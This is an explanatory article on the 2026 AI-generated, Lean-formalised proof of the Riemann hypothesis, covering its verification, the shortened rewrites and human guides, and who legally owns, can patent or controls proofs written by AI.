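Mathematicians have learned from formalising a proof before. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked the Lean community to verify a theorem of his that he was not quite sure of. During the work, Johan Commelin found that a simpler construction could replace a piece of older theory in the proof, and Scholze said that he had learned what made his own argument work. People wrote that code by hand over eighteen months and had to think about each lemma as they went. AI wrote the code for the Riemann proof, so mathematicians have to do that thinking afterwards.

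*Finding the key lemmas.* In Lean, you can assume a lemma instead of proving it and check that the rest of the proof still follows. If it does, everything hard about the lemma is confined to its own proof. Naskręcki's atlas includes two such checks. They confirm that the second and third steps of the proof need only the ceiling from the first, so a reader who wants the new ideas can go straight to the ceiling.

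Volunteers also measured the archive and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. If the new ideas are mainly in the final argument, they are somewhere in its about 1.1 million lines.

The names of definitions in the code can mislead readers. If a definition deep in the code were so loose that every object satisfied it, the final theorem would still be true, because it uses Mathlib's definitions and the kernel checked every step. But a reader who trusted the loose definition's name would wrongly think that the lemmas around it proved something interesting. Lean does not check that a definition matches its name, so people have to check the definitions in whatever they hope to reuse.

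*Shortening.* The volunteers first tried to delete code that the final theorems never use. This would have shortened the code by about 8% at most, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. It builds in an hour or two on an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Rubinstein reports that six different kernels had accepted the rewrite by the next day.

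A reduction of more than 99% in five days shows that little of the original length was due to the mathematics. Alpöge had guessed that most of it was unnecessary. But a short proof can be as obscure as a long one, and Sernau's team evidently thought so too, since they also published a readers' edition of about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide.

Rubinstein, a number theorist, finished the first version of a guide to the proof one day after the announcement, with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. The second version, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It works through the simplest case in full and shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, all of which still need proofs.

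*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), published on 2 December, has a similar gap. Olga Holtz gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average over primes, which she needs to know only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She says she does not derive the arithmetic bound that her argument depends on. Like Rubinstein's guide, her paper explains the step from the hard estimate to the theorem, which was always the more familiar part.

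Baiying Liu attempted to write out the whole proof. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on the published literature and never refers to the Lean code. It has more than 550 pages in six parts. The third part bounds the volume of a certain lattice from above, the fifth bounds a determinant from below, and the last turns these estimates into the result about primes. If the text is right, a specialist can now read the entire argument in the ordinary way.

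Liu's paper could contain mistakes even if the Riemann hypothesis is true. It came out within five days of Sernau's rewrite, so AI presumably drafted much of it. The Lean certificate covers the code and not Liu's prose, and the two can differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result did not match the written one. A mistake in Liu's prose would not invalidate the theorem, but someone who tried to build on the faulty page could waste months.

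In October, experts needed less than two weeks to analyze the quasi-Riemann proof, a 199-page paper that used some of their own techniques. For the November proof, people first had to produce a version worth reading, which is nearly three times as long and draws on many more fields. Few number theorists know both the analytic half and the theory of Galois representations that the ceiling requires.

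One sign of progress would be someone using the method for a new purpose. Liu already cites an extension that Axiom Math published on 29 November, which shows that the method can be adapted. But an AI company may be able to adapt a proof that nobody there can explain. A better sign would be a specialist who can predict where the method will work and where it will fail.

The incentives for becoming that specialist are weak, as they were for the October papers. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that mathematicians define what he calls a "motivated explanation" and give a new and compelling one the kind of academic credit that a new proof used to earn. The Riemann hypothesis would be a good first case, since nobody can compete to prove it any longer.

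On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Mathematicians can question Alpöge, who worked on the proof with Claude, whereas they had nobody to question about most of OpenAI's October papers. He expects the argument to become far simpler and plans to write it up properly and give talks about it.

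## Who owns a proof written by an AI

On 22 November, two days after the Riemann proof came out, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked on Mastodon whether a proof that an employee generates belongs to the company as "work for hire". The post also asked whether nobody owns the proof if an AI generated it and there is no copyright, and whether an author's moral rights apply at all.

Nobody can own a published theorem in any country. In the United States, if a model wrote the proof, nobody owns most of its wording either. Companies can still control a lot through contracts and secrecy, which work whether or not a proof has a human author.

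### Copyright covers the wording

Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The TRIPS agreement of 1994, which binds the members of the World Trade Organization, excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such" from copyright. The US Supreme Court had already settled the point for American law in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which an accountant's widow tried to stop a rival from selling account books that used her husband's bookkeeping system. The court ruled that the copyright in his book did not extend to the system. It added that the copyright in a mathematical work cannot stop an engineer from using its methods.

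So anyone may use Levent Alpöge's theorem, teach it, or write out the proof in new words. When there are very few ways to word something, even the wording is free to use, which American lawyers call merger. Mathlib, for example, already defines the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who proves it in Lean has to state it in almost the same line. A proof leaves far more choice. Alpöge's took 17 million lines, and his colleagues at Anthropic proved the same five theorems in about 76,000. Copyright could protect choices like these if a person had made them.

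### Who counts as the author

American copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and listed his own machine as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025 (*Thaler v. Perlmutter*), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

Few mathematicians want to name a machine as the author. A January 2025 report by the US Copyright Office matters more to them. The Office concluded that prompts alone, however detailed, do not give a user enough control over the wording to count as its author. The user owns what she writes herself, and can own her creative changes to the machine's text or her creative arrangement of it.

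Under the American work-for-hire rule, an employer counts as the author of whatever its employees write as part of their jobs. But there has to be some human writing for the employer to own. Thaler argued that his machine was like an employee, and lost. So Anthropic owns at most the passages that Alpöge wrote himself, if writing them was part of his job.

The United Kingdom has a rule for works without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is whoever makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The copyright lasts fifty years after the year of creation, so a proof from 2026 would be out of copyright in 2077.

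Parliament passed this rule long before language models existed. When a mathematician gets a proof from a commercial chatbot, the person who made the arrangements might be the mathematician or the company that runs the model. For its October papers, OpenAI was both the user and the company running the model. It is also doubtful whether a machine's text can be original in the legal sense, because the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that originality depends on an author's free and creative choices. The government suggested abolishing the rule in a consultation that opened in December 2024.

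The European Union has no special rule for computer-generated works. Since *Infopaq* (2009) its Court of Justice has protected a text only if it is the author's own intellectual creation. In 2023 a court in Prague denied protection to a picture that an image generator had made from a user's prompt. A model's proof would probably not be protected either, although somebody who reworked it sentence by sentence would have a claim to the new version.

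Suppose a number theorist gets a forty-page proof from a model, rewrites one section and adds a five-page introduction. In the United States she owns the introduction and her changes to that section, and anyone may copy the rest. In Britain she may own all forty-five pages. In the EU her rights are similar to those in the United States.

Moral rights are an author's rights to be named and to object to distortions of the work. In much of Europe, authors keep them even after selling the copyright. American federal law grants them only for certain works of visual art, and British law does not grant them for computer programs or computer-generated works. They belong to a human author and cover a particular text, so a French mathematician can insist on being named on her paper but has no moral right to be cited for the theorem.

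### OpenAI's papers and Alpöge's code

OpenAI refused in August to claim human authorship of its ten proofs, as Noqta (2026) also reported. That would make it hard for the company to claim American copyright in the arguments as the model wrote them, though it still owns whatever its staff added when they prepared the manuscripts. Tristan Buckmaster would have similar difficulty claiming copyright in the Euler paper that he called "AI slop".

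Most publishers follow a rule, quoted by the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper or manage copyright and licence agreements. The blog had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted and checked the unit-distance proof in May. Sébastien Bubeck objected that the proof was an achievement of the whole company. American copyright law allows a company to be the author of its employees' writing, but journals usually want people as authors because somebody has to answer for the argument. If a model wrote the text, a journal gains very little by asking for exclusive rights, since anyone else in the United States may print the same proof.

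A volunteer project depends on these rules. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found OpenAI's October papers hard to follow and short of citations, and in *oai-math-revised*, on Terence Tao's blog, they invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite the papers. Publishing a revised version of somebody else's paper normally requires permission. American volunteers need none for the passages the model wrote, and they own the improvements they write themselves. British volunteers would be safer with a licence from OpenAI.

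OpenAI's announcement of the release described procedures for revisions and citations but did not mention a licence. If a public repository on GitHub has no licence, the site's terms let other users view the files and copy them within GitHub, and ordinary copyright governs everything else. An open licence would add few rights in the United States, because the company can only license rights it has. But it would save volunteers from working out which sentences a person wrote and which country's law applies.

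The Lean code for the Riemann proof appears to be almost entirely the model's work, so probably nobody owns it in the United States. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that the archive's only direct dependency is Mathlib, which hundreds of people wrote. The contributors keep the copyright in their code but publish it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including companies, build on it as long as they keep the notices in place. The contributors have no legal claim to a share in the theorem.

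### Patents and the matrix multiplication method

Theorems cannot be patented either, although patents, unlike copyright, protect the way something works. American judges treat mathematical formulas as unpatentable abstract ideas, and the European Patent Convention excludes discoveries and mathematical methods "as such". In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), two inventors at Bell Labs sought a patent on a way of converting numbers from one binary notation to another. The Supreme Court refused because the result "in practical effect would be a patent on the algorithm itself".

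An invention that uses mathematics can be patented. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber in which a computer kept recalculating the curing time from a well-known equation and opened the press at the right moment. The inventors could stop others from using the process, but not from using the equation for other purposes.

OpenAI's method for multiplying matrices is a good test case because it is both a theorem and a procedure. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists it with other fast methods from the October release, including one for multiplying whole numbers and one for Fourier transforms, which engineers use to process signals. For two matrices with n = 10,000 rows and columns, the method students learn needs n³, or 10¹², multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs about n^2.81, or roughly 1.7 × 10¹¹. OpenAI's method needs about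 n^2.25, or 10⁹, if you ignore constant factors.

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a practical version of OpenAI's method would be very valuable. But its constant factors may make it impractical. For decades, the methods with the best exponents have had constants so large that nobody uses them. If OpenAI's method has the same drawback, a patent on it would be worth little.

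OpenAI could not patent the theorem that the method exists, or its November theorem that no method has a smaller exponent. A claim to the method itself, as a list of steps for multiplying any two matrices, looks much like the claim that failed in *Benson*. Adding that a computer carries out the steps would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable.

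The company would have a better chance of getting a patent on a chip whose memory layout suits the method, or on a way of dividing the work among processors that reduces the traffic between them, because either would improve the machine. The European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners are similar. An algorithm does not qualify merely because it is faster, but it may if its designer adapted it to the inner workings of a computer. The Office's example is an algorithm for polynomials that uses the hardware's word size to its advantage.

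A patent also needs a human inventor, as courts in the United States and Britain ruled in two more cases that Thaler lost. Under guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025, an AI is a tool, and a person must have conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete, working invention. Giving a model a famous problem and recognising that the answer is good does not count as conception. Most of the October results came from a single prompt. If OpenAI's staff did no more than that for matrix multiplication, the method may have no inventor, and an American patent on it would be invalid even if the subject matter qualified. An engineer who then designed a chip for the method could be the inventor of the chip.

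The European Patent Office also requires applicants to name a human inventor, but it does not check whether they have named the right one. A rival could still raise the issue in court.

Companies have patented mathematics of this kind before. In 1988 AT&T obtained a patent on Narendra Karmarkar's method for linear programming, which it presented as a way of allocating resources such as telephone lines. American courts have since become stricter, and the patent might not survive today. In 2022 DeepMind published faster ways of multiplying small matrices that its system AlphaTensor had found, and the researchers disclosed a plan to apply for a patent on material in the paper. In September 2025 a panel at the US patent office set aside a ruling that a DeepMind method for training models was too abstract to patent.

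Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether any of them has applied for a patent on a mathematical result from 2026, because patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after the first filing. If OpenAI filed one shortly before the October release, it would become public around April 2028.

When OpenAI released the papers on 6 October 2026, it lost the chance to patent in Europe anything in them that it had not already filed, because European law requires an invention to be new on the day of filing. American law gives inventors a year to file after their own publication, so OpenAI has until 6 October 2027 in the United States. Publishing also stops other people from patenting the same method, which is one reason companies sometimes publish results that they do not intend to patent. If OpenAI did get a patent, it could restrict only the use of the method, and anyone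 could still teach it, cite it or prove a better theorem.

### What users and employees agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally claim the proofs that their customers obtain. Their standard terms give the user whatever rights the company has in the output, "if any", and in the United States there may be none. A user may publish the proof, sell it or keep it private, and the AI company cannot demand a share. But if another user asks the same question and gets nearly the same proof, the first user has no claim against the second.

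The terms for prompts matter more to a mathematician with an unfinished idea. Users keep whatever rights they have in the text they type, but they also let the company use it in certain ways, which for a personal ChatGPT account include training unless the user opts out. The valuable part of a prompt may be an unpublished lemma, and owning the prompt does little to protect it because the copyright covers only the wording. Only a promise about use or confidentiality can protect the lemma.

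Axios said the September dispute raised the question of whether AI companies are competing with their own customers. Such competition is legal. Buckmaster could sue if OpenAI had trained on his drafts in breach of its own terms, but probably not if the terms of his account allowed it. Even if he won, a court could not restore a mathematician's priority for a theorem, and the damages would be small. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or the fees of the past twelve months, whichever is greater, which comes to $2,400 for someone on the $200-a-month plan.

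Andreas Thom's complaint is harder to turn into a legal claim. *Авторство відкриттів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Gizmodo article, describes it more fully than the earlier reports. Thom and Gábor Kun had discussed their work with ChatGPT, and Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations could have reached the model that built the non-sofic group, through training or directly. Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, told him they had not. Thom contrasts this flat denial with OpenAI's later, more guarded statement about user data and the Navier-Stokes proof, and thinks a company should make clear how much it knows. Unless OpenAI had promised Thom and Kun not to train on their conversations, his complaint is about candour, and he has little legal recourse.

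Employees have usually agreed to much more. Technology companies typically require staff to hand over inventions and writings connected with the business and to keep company information confidential. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, limits such contracts. Under section 2870 of its Labor Code, an employer cannot claim an invention that an employee made entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless it relates to the employer's business or research.

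For a mathematician at an AI company, that leaves little protection. Alpöge and Buckmaster called their work on fluids a personal collaboration, but Alpöge used Claude, and proving theorems with Claude is very close to what Anthropic does. The company could at least argue that it controls the results, though there is no sign that it has done so. Employers can also influence when a result comes out. According to Torres, Alpöge wrote that the timing of the Riemann announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

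Universities are more generous with papers than with inventions. Stanford's policy leaves the copyright in scholarly works with the people who write them, but requires them to assign to the university any potentially patentable invention they make in the course of their jobs or with more than incidental use of its resources. A Stanford professor who finds a fast algorithm would own the copyright in the paper but would probably have to assign any patent on the algorithm to the university. Many mathematicians have moved from rules like these to a company's contract. One is Alpöge, whom Maier describes as a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic.

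Contracts can transfer ownership, but mathematicians do not accept that they can transfer authorship. In October, theHigherGeometer quoted Giovanni Mongardi's argument that everyone considers it unacceptable to buy a finished paper and publish it as your own, even if you rewrite it and learn what is in it, while some people accept putting a known question to a language model, understanding the answer and writing it up. Mongardi thinks nobody could tell the two practices apart, so in a world where AI proves the results, nobody can claim to be the author of a result.

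Copyright law does not separate the two cases in the way he wants. The buyer of a ghostwritten paper can own the copyright in all of it, while the person who used the model may own it only in the sentences she rewrote. Copyright offices do not require authors to meet the mathematicians' norm that AGMAI describes, which is to understand the argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

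Mongardi may also be too pessimistic, because people can disclose what they did. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians would examine, correct and attribute AI proofs. He points out that somebody chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the search and picked the final argument, while the AI generated the text. Of these contributions, only generating the text produces what copyright law protects, and a machine did that. A public record could credit all of them, as long as people told the truth.

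### Keeping a result secret

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The American statute covers scientific information and formulas, so it can give a company legal control over a theorem itself, and it does not require a human author. The protection ends when the theorem is published. Even before then, the law does not stop anyone who finds the theorem independently from using or publishing it.

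In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, and were adding safeguards against the models helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

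The companies cited safety, which is a good reason, since publishing an attack before people can replace the affected systems could do great harm. But withholding the results has the same effect on other mathematicians as a commercial secret, because they cannot check the results, build on them or find out whose earlier work the models used. The companies can enforce the restriction against employees and contractors who have promised confidentiality, but not against a professor who finds the same weakness independently. A patent would not get round the secrecy either, because the US government can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would endanger national security.

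Keeping a mathematical result secret does not stop others from finding it independently and getting the credit or a patent. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way of encrypting messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method at MIT in 1977 and published it, and it became famous as RSA, after their initials. MIT patented a communications system that used the method, although the number theory behind it goes back to Euler.

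András Juhász writes in Proofs and Prompts that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Copyright and patent law are fairly compatible with this goal because both leave published theorems free to use, but secrecy is not. Companies can also keep their models secret, and OpenAI published its October proofs without releasing the model that found them. By withholding its model, a company can give its theorems away and still control who is able to find the next ones.

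### What authors can claim when models learn from their papers

Many mathematicians worry, Coda Story reports, that AI companies have absorbed everyone's work and are reproducing it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, compare the use of AI to the use of data from medical experiments on prisoners in the Second World War. They do not think the two are equally bad, but say that in both cases people must decide whether to use something valuable that came from a questionable source. Thom thinks that models can find new solutions largely because of what people created, and that this makes it unclear who owns the results.

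A judge would consider only whether the company copied protected text without permission and, if so, whether an exception allows it. In the United States the exception is fair use, and the rulings so far favour AI companies, with limits.

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) a federal judge in California found that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covered registered books, so the author of a monograph might receive money and the author of a research paper would not.
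- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days later, another judge in the same court ruled for the company because the authors had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books. He added that such training will often be illegal.
- In September 2026 an appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the larger question is still open.

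Research mathematicians would have serious difficulty showing harm to the market, because nobody pays them for copies of their papers. Someone who wrote a calculus textbook could argue that students now ask a chatbot instead of buying the book. But a mathematician who wrote a paper on Galois representations lost no sales when a model was trained on it. The model may have helped someone else prove a theorem she was about to prove, but copyright does not protect her against that.

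Many authors have transferred their copyright to a journal's publisher, so the publisher is often the one entitled to sue. It can also sell the articles for AI training. In 2024 the owner of Taylor & Francis, which publishes many mathematics journals, announced a deal worth at least $10 million that gave Microsoft access to its content. Mathematicians almost never register their papers, but authors who still own their copyright must register a work that first appeared in the United States before they can sue. They generally need to have registered it before the infringement to get more than their actual losses.

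A preprint's licence may not stop companies from training AI on the text. The most common licence on arXiv allows the server to distribute the paper but gives readers no further permission. Creative Commons licences let readers copy the text if they name the author, and some versions exclude commercial use. Rammal, Patel and colleagues, who did much of their work at Meta, chose a non-commercial version for *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026). But a licence only sets conditions for uses that need permission, and if training is fair use, a company needs none.

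Copyright is harder to apply when AI translates a textbook into Lean, as thousands of AI agents do in AutoformBot, a system built by Rammal and colleagues. Translating a novel requires the author's permission, but a translation into Lean drops the prose and mostly keeps definitions, theorems and logical steps, which copyright does not protect. The textbook's author would have a stronger claim if the Lean library also closely followed the book's selection and order of topics.

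European authors can do more in advance. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a text copy it for computer analysis, unless the copyright holder has reserved this right. For online texts, the reservation must be machine-readable. The Leiden Declaration's request for opt-outs in publishing contracts fits this system, because an author who has given the copyright to a publisher has to persuade the publisher to make the reservation. The British exception covers only non-commercial research, but this limit does little to protect authors if a company trains its models abroad.

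A model's output can also infringe copyright. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them almost word for word. A mathematician could make a similar claim if a chatbot reproduced the introduction to their paper in the same way.

This seldom happens in the disputes about mathematics. In August, Fournier-Facio complained to Scientific American about OpenAI's press release on its non-sofic group. The release seemed to ignore two earlier papers that had brought the problem closer to a solution. Copyright law does not require a company to mention earlier work in its publicity. If the company uses a paper's ideas but not its sentences, the mathematicians who wrote it have no copyright claim, even if they have a good case by academic standards. American law forbids removing an author's name from a copy of a work, but an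 argument restated in new words is not a copy. Even a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution does not require anyone to cite a theorem.

### The rules applied to the autumn's proofs

The table leaves out the theorems themselves, which belong to nobody in all three cases. Nobody has tested these answers in court.

| | September: Navier-Stokes (OpenAI) | October: results on hundreds of problems (OpenAI) | November: Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) |
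|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code, United States | OpenAI owns what its staff wrote. Nobody owns the rest. | The same, but staff probably wrote a smaller share. | Alpöge or Anthropic owns any text that he wrote. Probably nobody owns the Lean code. |
| Text and code, United Kingdom | Possibly OpenAI, until the end of 2076. | Possibly OpenAI, until the end of 2076. | Possibly Alpöge or Anthropic, until the end of 2076. |
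| Patents | None on the theorem. | Possible for practical uses of the algorithms, if a person conceived them. | None on the theorem. |
| Contracts | OpenAI's terms govern what it could do with Buckmaster's drafts. | A licence would settle who may revise the papers. | Alpöge's employment contract may limit what he controls. |
| Complaints the law could reach | Use of private drafts in breach of the terms. | Passages that repeat earlier papers word for word. | A breach of contract or confidence, which nobody has alleged. |
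| Complaints only professional norms can address | Racing two people to a result after a rumour, and pressing one of them over authorship. | Missing citations, poor exposition and the unpaid work of reading. | Releasing a proof that nobody could explain. |
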